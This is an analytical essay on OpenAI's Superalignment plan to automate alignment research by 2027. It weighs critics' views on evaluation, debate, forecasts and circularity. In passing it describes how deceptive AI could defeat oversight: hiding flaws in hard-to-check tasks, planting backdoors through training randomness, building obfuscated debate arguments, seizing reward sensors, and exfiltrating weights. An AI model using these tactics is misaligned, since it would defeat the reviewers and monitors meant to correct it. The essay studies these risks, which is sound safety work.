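| 99% | 100x | 17x | 3.2x |
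| 99.9% | 1,000x | 20x | 3.3x |

If review takes 5% of the original work time, automating 99% of the work gives a speedup of about 17x. Automating 99.9% adds very little, and no amount of automation can get past 20x. The time spent checking soon matters far more than how much work the AI can do.

In an online discussion of the plan, one sceptic thought a speed-up of more than 3x unlikely, but admitted to having no way to calculate the number. The sceptic argued that skilled researchers would have to spend time judging outputs to train the system and then more time checking its results, and that AI systems are already good at hiding errors in work that looks right. If 99% of the work is automated, a 3x speed-up means that review takes about 32% of the original time, which is high but not absurd for a proof or an argument in which any line could be wrong.

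Leike's own example suggests that review takes much less time. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write, and that four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it between them. Review then takes 1.2% of the original time, and automating 99% of the work gives a speed-up of about 45x. But if only one AI-written paper in ten is worth keeping, people have to review ten to get one, so review rises to 12% and the speed-up falls to less than 8x. The quality of the AI's work therefore matters even if reviewers never make a mistake.

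AI assistants could reduce $r$, which is why scalable oversight was central to the plan, but they can't do much to shorten waiting times. Leike told Filan that large training runs usually take a few months, and that this would slow any attempt by AI systems to improve themselves. These waits would also slow alignment research that depends on such runs.

### Is checking research easier than doing it?

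All of this relies on Leike's premise that "evaluation is easier than generation". He told Wiblin it was one of his main reasons for optimism, and he had argued for it at length in the December essay.

He began with mathematics, where most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems has solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and people who could never build a smartphone can compare two of them. Companies judge their employees in much less time than the employees spend working. At NeurIPS, pairs of committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, although reviewing a paper took about a hundredth of the time that writing it did.

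Leike also gave counterexamples to the principle that checking work is easier than doing it. It is easy to sign your own name and hard to tell whether a signature is genuine. Shops sell a lot of bad nutritional supplements because customers can't test them without laboratory equipment. He said that his supporting examples did not prove the principle for alignment research but were "gesturing very heavily" towards it.

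Mowshowitz disputed nearly all of them. He argued that the point about mathematics holds only if what counts as a solution is exactly specified, and that judging a chess position well takes nearly the same skill as playing well. He also said that most of the 1,000 hours behind a paper are spent on operations, paperwork and writing up, so comparing them with review time is like comparing 20 hours of painting a house with 20 seconds of deciding whether the color is nice.

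He also thought 77% was a bad score, and calculated that at least one evaluation in eight must be wrong. This is about right if committees make independent mistakes at the same rate, since a 13% error rate produces 77% agreement. If a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, two committees deciding at random will already agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The real committees did only somewhat better than that, and were hardly reliable enough for research on which a great deal depends.

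His most important objection was that the average difficulty of evaluation is a poor guide to safety. If evaluation is easy for 99% of tasks and hard for 1%, honest mistakes will fall mostly among the easy tasks, where reviewers can find them, but a system that wants to deceive its reviewers will put its flaws in the other 1%. Every example in Leike's list is about the average.

Leike had conceded much of this in advance. He wrote that work made to deceive could be a lot harder to evaluate than honest work, and gave the example of an AI system that plants a backdoor in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of the trick would find nothing wrong with the code. He also asked whether checking code is still easier than writing it when running the code would be dangerous, since rewriting it from scratch might then be quicker.

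An AI's proposals can fool a reviewer even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. A reader of *A minimal viable product for alignment* commented that optimising for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. In Leike's question about the best of a million ideas, the one that looks best to a person may be the best idea, or it may be the one whose flaw is hardest to see. A larger pool makes both more likely to turn up.

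Leike's best reply is that human research has the same problem. If nobody can recognise a good alignment proposal, a person who finds the solution won't be able to convince anyone to use it. Any plan therefore requires some ability to evaluate proposals. But the ability people have now may not be enough for AI-written work, because an AI could produce a million proposals and submit the one that scores best, which human researchers don't do.

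The premise is also probably true of some alignment research and false of the rest. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* makes this point, and treats the difficulty of evaluation as the most interesting challenge in automating the field. An experiment with a measurable result is much easier to check than an argument about how a future system will behave. Research that is harder to check resembles the fuzzy tasks on which Leike's team at Anthropic made little progress in 2025. That result doesn't directly measure how hard checking is compared with doing, but it is evidence about whether assistance helps, and the plan needed assistance to work on exactly these tasks.

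### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate, another form of scalable oversight, was meant to check work too long for anyone to read. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. When one makes a claim, the other can attack it, and the argument then turns to the reasons for that claim. The judge follows this one line of argument until it reaches a step small enough to assess. An honest debater should be able to lead the judge to any flaw in a dishonest debater's case.

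In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power can let a judge with little time settle questions that would take far too long to check directly. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges, and found a way to beat it. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long whose prime factors nobody has found. The honest debater can use a mathematical test to prove that it has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which one without finding a factor, and nobody can do that.

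Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the two arguments look so different. But they found that they could build arguments of this kind that were hard to tell from honest ones for all the physics questions they were studying. To build one, the dishonest debater keeps adding claims that sound relevant and that have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough of them, the debater has many false claims to build on and doesn't know which ones they are.

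The judge then sees a long argument in which almost any step they check is fine. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length looks the same to the judge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might let people verify arguments too large for them to understand unaided, but only if the arguments are small compared with the computation used in training. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by arguments that small.

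Leike was not very troubled, and wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that an assistant could explain to people how the mathematical test works, so they could accept its result. The harder case is a model that makes a reliable guess but can't give evidence for it. He said the assistant would then point out that the evidence is missing, and people would throw the work away. This is safe if people stick to it, but it discards good research along with bad, and every discarded result adds to the review time in the speed-up formula.

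He was blunter in the comments under a LessWrong link to OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that there had never been good reason to believe that debate or recursive reward modeling would scale indefinitely, and that he did not expect obfuscated arguments to block alignment research for a while. Paul Christiano, who had helped discover the problem of obfuscated arguments, largely agreed. He thought these methods were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, but saw little sign that obfuscated arguments were a practical problem for systems only modestly superhuman.

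So Christiano and Leike disagreed less about obfuscated arguments than the critics did, but they still differed over what people should evaluate. Christiano wanted people to judge an AI system's proposed actions before anyone carried them out. He thought Leike saw a larger role for systems that run experiments and for judging those systems by their results, as an employer would. Christiano pointed out that supervisors who approve only what they understand lose the benefit of anything the AI knows that they don't, while rewarding results gives the AI a reason to seize control of the sensors and computers that record them.

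Leike framed the open question as a contest between attack and defense. A smart system tries to slip something malicious, such as code, past a motivated person helped by a similarly smart system trained to find it. The plan works as long as the defenders usually win. In 2023 nobody had evidence about which side would win at the level of capability the plan required, because no model was yet good enough to attack or defend at that level.

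## What did "four years" say about difficulty, and was it plausible?

Leike set the four-year target according to when a solution might be needed, rather than by adding up the work. One of Wiblin's listeners guessed that it was roughly when he expected AGI. Leike answered that nobody knew how the future would go, but that he and many others expected AI systems to become much more capable within a few years, and he wanted a solution before anyone needed it. He called four years a "middle ground", an ambitious deadline that he still thought the team could meet. He told Filan that he also wanted something usable even if AI progress was very fast.

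So the four-year target reflected both how hard alignment seemed and when superintelligence might arrive. The arrival date doesn't depend on how long alignment takes. If Leike had expected AI to progress slowly, he could have picked 2035 without changing his mind about how hard alignment is.

The number was also deliberately optimistic. Wiblin suggested it was a best-case scenario, the most ambitious target that didn't make Leike laugh, and Leike replied only that "a lot of things can be done in four years". Leike wrote on Twitter that he would rather have alignment solved too soon, which gave him a reason to choose an early date. People estimating how long a job will take usually try not to favor early or late dates. Still, his choice shows that he thought success by 2027 was possible, which put him at odds with anyone sure the problem would take decades.

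### Working back from 2027

Filan asked where the team would want to be after two years. Leike worked backwards from the deadline and gave a rough schedule.

- By mid-2025, the team would have a good idea of which techniques could align an automated researcher. It would have broken the problem down so far that nearly all the remaining work was engineering.
- By mid-2026, it would be mostly done with the automated researcher, provided that capable enough models existed.
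- By mid-2027, it would have solved the alignment of superintelligence.

This gave people about two years to work on the research problems, and they would have to make any breakthroughs of their own in that time. It left one year for superintelligence itself, when AI systems would do most of the work.

The schedule is even more lopsided when measured in labor. A team of 20 to 100 people would do 60 to 300 person-years of work in the first three years. Even at the low end of what Leike had in mind, the automated researchers would do about 52,000 person-years of work in the fourth, which would take a hundred people 520 years. The target was therefore compatible with alignment being an enormous problem, as long as the part that humans had to solve first was small.

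Leike's schedule depended on the progress of AI as much as on the calendar. If no model was good enough to do alignment research by 2026, he said, the project might take longer, "but for the best reasons", because superintelligence would also be further away and the problem less urgent. If AI progressed faster than expected, the team might not have four years and would have to change its plan.

The condition is reasonable, but it makes a missed deadline hard to interpret. We would learn a lot about how hard alignment is if capable models existed and nobody knew how to align them, but nothing if the team missed the deadline because models were too weak. The condition also assumes that models too weak to help with alignment are too weak to be very dangerous, and OpenAI had listed the opposite possibility as a serious caveat in 2022.

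### 85% and 15%

When Filan mentioned a play-money market that gave the project a 15% chance, Leike pointed out that the market was about succeeding within four years, which could be a much harder question than whether the plan would succeed. He gave an 85% chance that some version of the current plan would eventually align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier, but didn't give a number for the four-year deadline.

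The two figures are compatible. Someone who accepted both would think that, if the plan works at all, it has about an 18% chance (0.15/0.85) of working by mid-2027.

The 15% came from Manifold, a play-money betting site, and was not very solid. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that his bet of 25 units had moved the price by a whole percentage point. The market also relied on the team's own verdict, so bets on success would pay out if the team wrongly believed it had succeeded. Mowshowitz bet against success partly because he trusted the team not to fool itself. He thought a 15% chance of real success would be "amazingly great", especially if the other 85% meant failing gracefully and learning from it.

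Taken at face value, what does 15% in four years say about how long the problem takes? Suppose that the chance of success in any year is always $p$. The chance of failing four years running is $(1-p)^4$, so

$$(1-p)^4 = 0.85 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.04$$

At 4% a year, success becomes more likely than not after

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.96} \approx 17 \text{ years}$$

or in about 2040. If we also allow for Leike's 15% chance that the plan never works, the figure rises only to about 18 years.

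But a constant rate is a poor model of this plan. Leike didn't expect to solve superintelligence alignment in the first two years. He expected to build something that would make research much faster, after which success would be far more likely. Very different assumptions about the yearly chance of success fit the same 15%.

| Chance of success each year | Chance by mid-2027 | Time until success is more likely than not |
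|---|---|---|
| Constant at 4% | 15% | About 17 years |
| Zero for three years, then 15% a year | 15% | About 7 years |
| About 1% in the first year, doubling every year | 15% | About 6 years |

The rate could also fall, because the best ideas might fail early or somebody might build an unaligned superintelligence, leaving no later chance to get it right. If the rate fell, the chance of success might never reach one half. So a market price for 2027 is very weak evidence of how long alignment would take without a deadline.

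The 15% estimate also depends on more than the difficulty of alignment. To meet the target, the AI industry had to produce a capable enough model by about 2026, the team had to align it, and the model had to solve the rest of the problem within a year. A forecaster who gave each step a 53% chance, assuming the earlier ones succeeded, would also get 15%. The first step has nothing to do with alignment, but failure there could be enough to miss the target.

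### Where the optimism came from

Leike gave Filan five reasons for his 85% estimate. RLHF had worked better than he expected, and he had great confidence in language models. He also thought that the field could now measure its progress, that evaluating research is easier than doing it, and that a human-level researcher is a more modest goal than an aligned superintelligence.

Years earlier, many researchers had expected to reach advanced AI by training agents in games and simulated worlds. Such an agent might become very capable without learning much about people. A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about what humans want and how they think about morality, and people can talk to it.

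Filan objected that he had no compact description of how a superintelligence should behave, so a model couldn't find one in anything he had written. Leike thought the model wouldn't need one, because it would be good at predicting what Filan would say about a given situation. He thought the hard part would be getting it to act on that knowledge, and compared the danger to a very competent sociopath who knows exactly what people want and decides not to do it. This seems right, but it limits how much language models help. They make it easier to convey what people want, while the four-year target was mostly about getting a system to do it and knowing whether it had.

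Leike also thought that language models suited the plan because most alignment research can be written as text in and text out, including the conceptual work where people don't know what to do next. He saw no strong reason why a model trained to predict the next word would develop long-term goals. Filan pointed out that people who write text often have such goals. A scientist may write a paper to advance a research project or a career, and a model that learns to imitate the paper might pick up those goals. Leike replied that models learn simple patterns first, and that modeling a person who pursues a long-term plan is complicated, so he expected models to learn it late. But the ability to do original research presumably develops late too, so the argument is reassuring only if useful research ability develops first. Leike agreed that researchers would have to check this by experiment.

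On measurement, Leike argued that a team with a number to improve can try changes and keep the ones that help. He thought that improving the available metrics had a good chance of leading to the automated researcher, but he didn't think it would lead all the way to an aligned superintelligence.

His move from 60% to 85% raised the odds from 1.5:1 to about 5.7:1. To justify that, what he learned that year had to be almost four times as likely if the plan would eventually work as if it would not. Paul Christiano doubted that this kind of evidence was so informative. Commenting on Leike's 2022 essay, he said that it cited as evidence successes he would have strongly expected anyway, and left out the matching reasons for pessimism, such as things that had not worked well yet. If RLHF was going to work on chatbots whether or not superintelligence can be aligned, its success shouldn't move the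 odds much.

Leike could answer that he had not expected RLHF to work so well. His surprise is a good reason for him to have changed his mind, but a weaker one for people who had expected RLHF to work that well.

### Can anyone schedule work they can't describe?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the plan amounted to little more than hoping "the AI figures it out". Alex Lawsen, who liked the plan, asked him what OpenAI could have written in a post of that length to reassure him. Habryka said it would have helped if OpenAI had admitted that success would be extremely hard to recognise, and that AI might become dangerous long before it was useful for safety research. But he suspected that no short post could reassure him, because the hard parts of alignment are the ones people are too confused about to describe. He asked what Einstein could have posted before coming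 up with relativity, and argued that by the time someone can explain such an idea in a short post, most of the work is done.

If Habryka is right, the mid-2025 milestone is the weak point of the schedule, because a team can't tell whether it has reduced a problem to engineering until it can say what the problem is.

Leike accepted a good deal of this. He told Filan that alignment was "still so vague and confusing", and that the lack of agreement about what counts as good research was evidence that the problem is hard. But he didn't think people had to clear up all the confusion themselves, since the automated researcher could help. RLHF gives his view some support, because it made models much more useful before anyone had explained what alignment is. So he and Habryka disagreed about whether the confusing parts already matter at human level or only above it. Habryka thought they came early,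 and Leike was betting the team could put most of them off.

### How would the team know it was failing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone, asked Leike on Twitter how he would know if the team was failing or progressing too slowly. Leike said the team would measure progress on each part of its research, watch how quickly AI was developing, and see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went. Another user asked whether GPT-5 would need superintelligence-level alignment. Leike didn't think so, but he expected GPT-5 to be more capable than GPT-4, so its alignment would be an indicator of progress.

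Mowshowitz called it "fatal" to judge superintelligence alignment by the alignment of current models. The project existed because methods might work on GPT-5 and fail later. For example, he expected Constitutional AI to work only on models capable enough to follow the procedure but not capable enough to get around it. He also thought a method that eventually works might fail on GPT-5 because the model is too weak to use it.

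Leike replied in the comments that it depends on what people infer. He agreed that a better-aligned GPT-5 wouldn't mean that anyone was solving superintelligence alignment. But he said that if his team was trying to align a human-level researcher, its techniques had to start working on an earlier model, and GPT-5 was a good candidate.

Both points are reasonable, and together they make GPT-5 a one-sided test. If the team's methods failed on GPT-5, that would be bad news for the schedule, because the automated researcher would be only about a year of work away. If the methods succeeded, the team would know only that it was not failing yet. The test is therefore a better answer to Yudkowsky's question about noticing failure than Mowshowitz allowed, but it would not detect the failures he was most worried about.

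Leike worried about an ambiguous result. He described to Filan a capable system that is probably aligned but still concerns a few experts, while the company loses something like a billion dollars for every week it waits. The experts ask for another week, look again and find nothing conclusive. He thought nobody would deploy a system that everyone agreed was misaligned, so the dangerous case is reasonable disagreement. A four-year deadline could easily end this way, without clear success or failure.

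### Is safety something people finish?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the idea of a finishing date. "One cannot just 'solve the AI alignment problem,'" he wrote on Twitter. "Let alone do it in 4 years." He argued that engineers made turbojets, cars and rockets reliable by continuously refining them, not by solving safety once and for all.

Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, strongly agreed that there is no single problem to solve. She said that avoiding catastrophe from AI would take continuous engineering and policy work, unlike P versus NP, a famous open question in mathematics that one proof would settle. But she was glad that people were preparing for AI systems that make all the decisions, because progress could be too fast to take the problem step by step.

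This difference matters more than whether anyone uses the word "solve". Continuous refinement works when early failures are small enough to learn from. It works for aircraft because a crash kills the people on board but leaves engineers able to build a better plane. Leike's plan also relied on refinement, but he wanted to do as much of it as possible on systems that were not yet dangerous. The deadline makes sense if read as the date by which that refinement had to be good enough.

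LeCun also thought it was too early to start. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post, quotes him comparing work on superhuman alignment to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so taken literally, the comparison would put superhuman AI about two decades away. Research done that far ahead might be about the wrong kind of machine.

OpenAI also wrote that superintelligence "seems far off now", but it wasn't confident enough in that to wait. If LeCun was right, four years of work would waste some salaries and computing time, whereas not starting could do far more harm if he was wrong. This is a good argument for beginning in 2023, but it doesn't make finishing by 2027 any more likely.

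### A spur to effort, with no penalty for missing it

Some people defended the target without claiming that it was accurate. Sherjil Ozair, an AI researcher, wrote on Twitter that Sutskever believes every problem is solvable, tries all the approaches that might work, and doesn't spend time on whether his beliefs are correct. Ozair allowed that the sceptics were probably right about the odds. But he wrote that it "takes irrationality to do hard things", and he thought it better to believe wrongly in a four-year solution than to believe that it was impossible and not try.

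Mowshowitz disagreed that attempting something unlikely to succeed requires irrationality. He had founded several companies knowing that each would probably fail, and most of them did. But he liked the target's ambition and didn't mind that OpenAI might miss it, since work that took six years might have taken seven without the deadline.

On this defence, the number is useful because of what it makes people do, whether or not it is a good estimate. That may be fair to Sutskever, but then nobody should cite the target as an expert's view of how hard alignment is. Too much optimism also carries a risk here that most start-ups don't face. A founder who overestimates a product usually loses money, but Habryka argued that excessive optimism at OpenAI and similar companies is one of the main ways everyone could die, whereas he could accept them being too cautious.

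Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, demanded that OpenAI make a binding commitment to abandon research on making AI more capable if it hadn't solved alignment within four years. Without that commitment, he said, the talk of safety was empty public relations.

Mowshowitz would have welcomed a commitment to halt capabilities work beyond some threshold, but thought something like it was already implied, because a company with a team devoted to aligning superintelligence presumably wouldn't build one while the team said it hadn't succeeded. He also saw a risk in making the promise binding, because a company that must stop unless it declares success has a strong reason to convince itself it has succeeded.

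That risk is real, but it exists without a promise too, as Leike's example of the billion dollars a week shows. Leike told Filan that after admitting it had missed the target, the team would consider whether it could get more time or should change its approach, but he didn't say how it would get more time. OpenAI had set a date for solving alignment but no limit on what it would build if the date passed, so a miss would not have restricted the people working on capabilities.

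### Thirty years, five years, ten per cent

Most other recent guesses about how long alignment would take were much longer than four years. Yudkowsky wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (TIME, March 2023) that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of that day. He thought that making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it wouldn't kill literally everyone, "could very reasonably take at least half that long". That would be at least 30 years, over seven times OpenAI's target. He added that a failed first attempt would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

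Yudkowsky got the figure by comparison with the age of a whole field, not from a list of the work to be done. He has supported it elsewhere with the history of neural networks. Researchers took decades to replace the sigmoid, a simple mathematical function used inside these networks, with the ReLU, which is even simpler and works better. The ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If something that simple took decades to find, a simple solution to alignment could also exist but be found too late.

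Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, also used 30 years, though only in what he called a crappy toy model. In that model, every alignment researcher with an original vision eventually succeeds, but only after following it for 30 years. Hiring more such people adds new directions without bringing the first success much closer. Soares thought that alignment, like general relativity, needs a lot of thinking in which each step builds on the last.

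This directly challenges Leike's final year. Running thousands of copies of an AI researcher gets a lot of work done in parallel, but it doesn't shorten a chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before. To fit 30 years of such thinking into one year, each line of research would have to move 30 times as fast as a human one. AI systems may well think that quickly, but they would still have to wait for experiments and large training runs.

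Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI credited as a contributor to its announcement, was more hopeful, though not about the work then under way. In an essay a few months earlier, he wrote that he saw very little research that addressed the core difficulties with a plan to solve them in under five years. He accepted an estimate of about 300 alignment researchers worldwide, against perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning, and counted about seven on OpenAI's scalable alignment team. But he thought the slow progress was almost no evidence that the problem was intractable, because the same amount of effort wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4 either. He wanted a crash programme like the one that produced the covid vaccines.

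Aschenbrenner attributed the poor record on alignment to a lack of effort, while Yudkowsky and Soares thought that much of the delay came from the nature of the problem and would remain after funding increased. The record up to 2023 can't settle this, because nobody had yet spent money and computing power on alignment at an industrial scale.

*How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026), a LessWrong essay, gives a more recent guess that perhaps 10% of the work is done, based mostly on the previous five years. If those five years produced the whole 10%, the rest would take another 45 years at the same pace, or about eight if the pace doubled every two years. The time left depends far more on how much AI speeds up research than on the 10% figure, which is a rough personal estimate.

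### What forecasters made of it

The target had a date, so people could bet on it, but they first had to agree on what success meant. In the comments on the Manifold market *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, a trader asked whether the "core technical challenges" were the ones Yudkowsky saw or the ones OpenAI saw. The market's creator said they were the ones Yudkowsky saw. The trader suggested that the answer might then already be no, because OpenAI could be working on a different problem. The creator was not sure enough of that to close the market early.

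Mowshowitz had also bet on an easier goal, a significant but incremental breakthrough, which he thought likely. A similar market, *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research before 2027?*, resolved to no on 17 May 2024, more than two and a half years early, as the team was breaking up. That result reflects the end of the team more than the difficulty of a breakthrough.

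The longest-running forecast is on Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities and build up a record of accuracy. On the day of the announcement, a user, NMorrison (2023), opened a question on whether OpenAI would announce by 30 June 2027 that it had solved the problem. By September 2025 the forecast was 1%, from 215 people, and it was still 1%, from 218 people, in a June 2026 copy of Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*.

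Little record remains of what forecasters thought at the start. A related question, Metaculus' *OpenAI solves alignment before June 30 2027?* (2023), opened in November 2023 during the fight over who would run OpenAI, and linked success to whether Sam Altman would be the next chief executive. At some point, Metaculus displayed a community figure of 11%. That figure may apply to only one outcome of the fight, so it is at best weak evidence that early forecasts were closer to Manifold's 15% than to 1%.

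The passing of time explains some of the fall. A constant 4% chance of success per year fits Manifold's 15%, and would leave a little over 4% for the 13 months remaining in June 2026. Forecasters reasonably gave only 1%, because OpenAI had disbanded the team and a company is unlikely to announce that it has met a target nobody there is still pursuing. The 1% is therefore a sensible forecast of what OpenAI will say by mid-2027, but poor evidence about whether four years of full effort could have been enough.

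A tiny play-money market with a later deadline, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align a superintelligence before 2030?*, was less pessimistic, at 21% in September 2025. But it concerns only what OpenAI will claim, and the company had set itself the higher standard of convincing other researchers. A Metaculus question comes closer to that standard by asking what share of alignment experts will consider the available techniques sufficient in a 2029 survey. The forecast share was 40.6% in September 2025 and 19.8% in June 2026. With fewer than 40 forecasters, a few people changing their minds could account for much of the drop, but even at 40.6%, most of the experts would remain unconvinced two years after OpenAI's deadline.

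## Is it circular to use AI to align AI?

Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, summed up OpenAI's plan on Twitter as "build AGI in 4 years and then tell it to solve alignment." To him and other critics, OpenAI seemed to need an aligned AI system to learn how to align AI systems. Leike replied in the comments on *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that this was "not a circular strategy." He compared the plan to building the first compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine code. He said it would be insane to write a modern compiler entirely in machine code, but programmers don't have to. They write a minimal one that way, then use it to compile a better one written mostly in the new language.

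A plan is circular if one of its steps can't begin until a later step has succeeded. Critics had four worries about OpenAI's plan that are easy to confuse. The AI doing the alignment research might have to be fully aligned before anyone could rely on it. It might be too dangerous by the time it was useful. It might pass its flaws on to each successor. Or it might speed up work on stronger AI more than work on alignment. Any of these could ruin the plan, but only the first would make it circular.

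### What would be left for it to solve?

Mowshowitz argued that nobody can isolate alignment as a narrow, safe domain, because it draws on general skills and knowledge. A human-level alignment researcher would therefore be more or less an AGI, and he asked why OpenAI thought it could align that system. Leahy told Reuters, "You have to solve alignment before you build human-level intelligence".

Filan said to Leike that the automated researcher would have to be smart and creative, able to plan towards a goal, and very good at thinking about misalignment. He asked what problems would be left for it to solve if the team could align a system like that.

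Leike thought plenty of alignment work would remain after the team had aligned an AI researcher. The team would have to align that researcher on only one kind of work, but a superintelligence could do almost anything, and people would have to align it on all of that. They would also want much more confidence in that alignment than a set of experiments can give, so he hoped for formal proofs.

On Twitter he told Leahy that alignment isn't binary, and that making a roughly human-level system aligned enough to solve alignment is much easier than "solving alignment once and for all". Leahy called this a sensible point, but now wanted to know how OpenAI would keep the system from exceeding human level.

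Leike also argued, more generally, that if the smartest humans could solve the hard problem, an AI system as smart as them should be able to solve it too. If they couldn't, he argued, no plan that relied on human researchers would work either.

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked this out more carefully in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He uses the term "alignment MVP", after the minimum viable product in Leike's 2022 essay, for AI labor that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which could do the same research. So if humans could align superintelligence unaided, they could also do it by building an alignment MVP first. It's also possible that they could only do it with an alignment MVP's help.

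That answers the simplest charge of circularity, since people can solve a smaller problem before a larger one. But Carlsmith's argument only shows that the smaller problem is no harder than the larger one, and Leike needed it to be much easier. If nine tenths of the difficulty lies in making a human-level system trustworthy, humans will still have to do that much of the work.

Mowshowitz suspected that alignment research needs unusually precise alignment, because mistakes in it are hard to notice and because a system can't align another one without understanding what alignment means. Carlsmith thinks an alignment MVP would be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, though he accepts that this is disputable. He also accepts that both routes may fail, in which case humanity would have to leave superintelligence unbuilt or enhance human researchers, for example by emulating their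 brains in software.

*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more bluntly that companies with this plan have admitted they can't solve the problem themselves, that they don't know how hard it is, and that they intend to solve it with a technique nobody has ever used. This is a good reason to keep other options open, but it doesn't show that any step in the plan depends on its own result.

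### Can it be useful before it is dangerous?

Yudkowsky has long objected that an AI system capable of real progress on alignment would already be catastrophically dangerous. If so, there would be no safe period in which to use it. Mowshowitz argued that human-level intelligence is a narrow target. A system that falls short of it won't help much, and one that overshoots may be beyond the team's ability to align, perhaps without anyone noticing.

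Leike replied that models had turned out to move through the human range fairly slowly. In 2023 he put GPT-4 at about the level of a well-read college undergraduate. He told Filan that the mix of abilities mattered more than the overall level. Knowing a lot of facts doesn't make a model particularly scary, but the model is scary if it can lie coherently, copy itself out of the company's computers, or persuade an engineer to send its weights somewhere. Developers can measure those abilities and compare them with how much the model helps with research.

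Leike thought small tasks would also help. A model that only suggests the next experiments has to do well over the next few thousand tokens, so it doesn't need goals that last for years. OpenAI had recently trained a reward model to judge each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the answer, with better results. Leike could accept some loss of capability from training this way, because the only real alternative was to hire more people, which doesn't scale well.

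These precautions conflict with OpenAI's aim of automating so much of the work. Leike gave a theorem prover as one example of a safe and useful system, since software can check every proof the prover writes. Mowshowitz agreed that such a system would help, then asked why OpenAI was describing a human-level researcher. A theorem prover leaves people to decide what is worth proving, and the safest systems will probably leave people the most work.

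Carlsmith thinks the safe period exists because he expects that any AI system capable of taking control from humans would also be capable of top-level alignment research. He points out that rogue systems would probably have to solve the alignment problem for themselves at some point. So somebody would probably have a system able to do this research for at least some time before a loss of control. However, this only shows that AI becomes useful for alignment research no later than it becomes dangerous. If the two happen at almost the same time, the safe period could be too short to use even if Carlsmith is right.

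Christiano took a middle position in 2023. He expected the risk of an AI takeover to be small in the near future but large eventually, and thought it "very plausible that you can get huge amounts of research out of AI systems" before the risk became significant. He didn't think methods such as debate would scale indefinitely, so people would need something else by the time the risk became large. He suggested new breakthroughs, judging how a system works instead of its results, or lucky facts about how models generalize.

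Mowshowitz found it very hard to see how anyone could get that much research out of AI systems without a substantial risk of takeover, either at the time or later. Christiano's position still seems the most sensible one to plan around, because it calls for using early AI labor to find replacement methods while that labor is still fairly safe, and it doesn't assume that the same methods will keep working as AI systems become more capable.

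Yudkowsky and Soares are much less hopeful. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they address the question "Can't we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?" in a chapter called "An Alchemy, Not a Science". As Steven Adler points out in his review, they don't believe that alignment is impossible. Their concern is that people normally solve hard problems through repeated attempts, but may get only one attempt with superintelligence.

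Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's central claim, which the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped quotes, is about a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". OpenAI could reply that an automated researcher is meant to find better techniques, but OpenAI would have to build that researcher with current ones. So the dispute is over how much research such a system could do before it was capable of a failure that nobody could undo. The answer depends on the order in which AI abilities develop, and it could make the plan fail without making it circular.

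### Ten handovers

Mowshowitz compared the plan to a game of telephone. If A aligns B, B aligns C and C aligns D, each system may pass on its flaws and add new ones. Each aligner is weaker than the system it aligns, so he expected alignment to get worse at each stage and doubted that anyone could recover what was lost.

Suppose that each handover succeeds with the same probability, whatever happened at the others. The chance that all ten succeed is then

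$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

At 90% reliability per handover, a failure is more likely than not by the seventh handover. At 99%, that takes 69 handovers. A method that does well in a single test may therefore be far too unreliable for a long chain.

Things change a lot if somebody can catch a failure and repair it before the next handover.

| What happens at the handovers | Chance that all ten succeed |
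|---|---|
| 10% fail and nobody notices | 35% |
| 10% fail, and a check catches 80% of the failures | 82% |
| The same, with a second independent check just as good | 96% |
| One check, but no check can detect half of the failures | 54% |
| Two checks, with the same half undetectable | 59% |
| The failure rate starts at 10% and halves each time | 81% |
| The failure rate starts at 1% and grows by half each time | 27% |

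One check reduces the rate of unnoticed failures from 10% to 2%, and a second reduces it to 0.4% if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. But checks that rely on similar models will probably miss many of the same failures. If half of the failures are undetectable by any check, a second check barely helps.

The handovers can also be correlated. If all ten depend on one shared assumption, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that all ten succeed is 90% instead of 35%. The drawback is that an early success establishes only that the assumption has held so far or that its failure hasn't shown yet.

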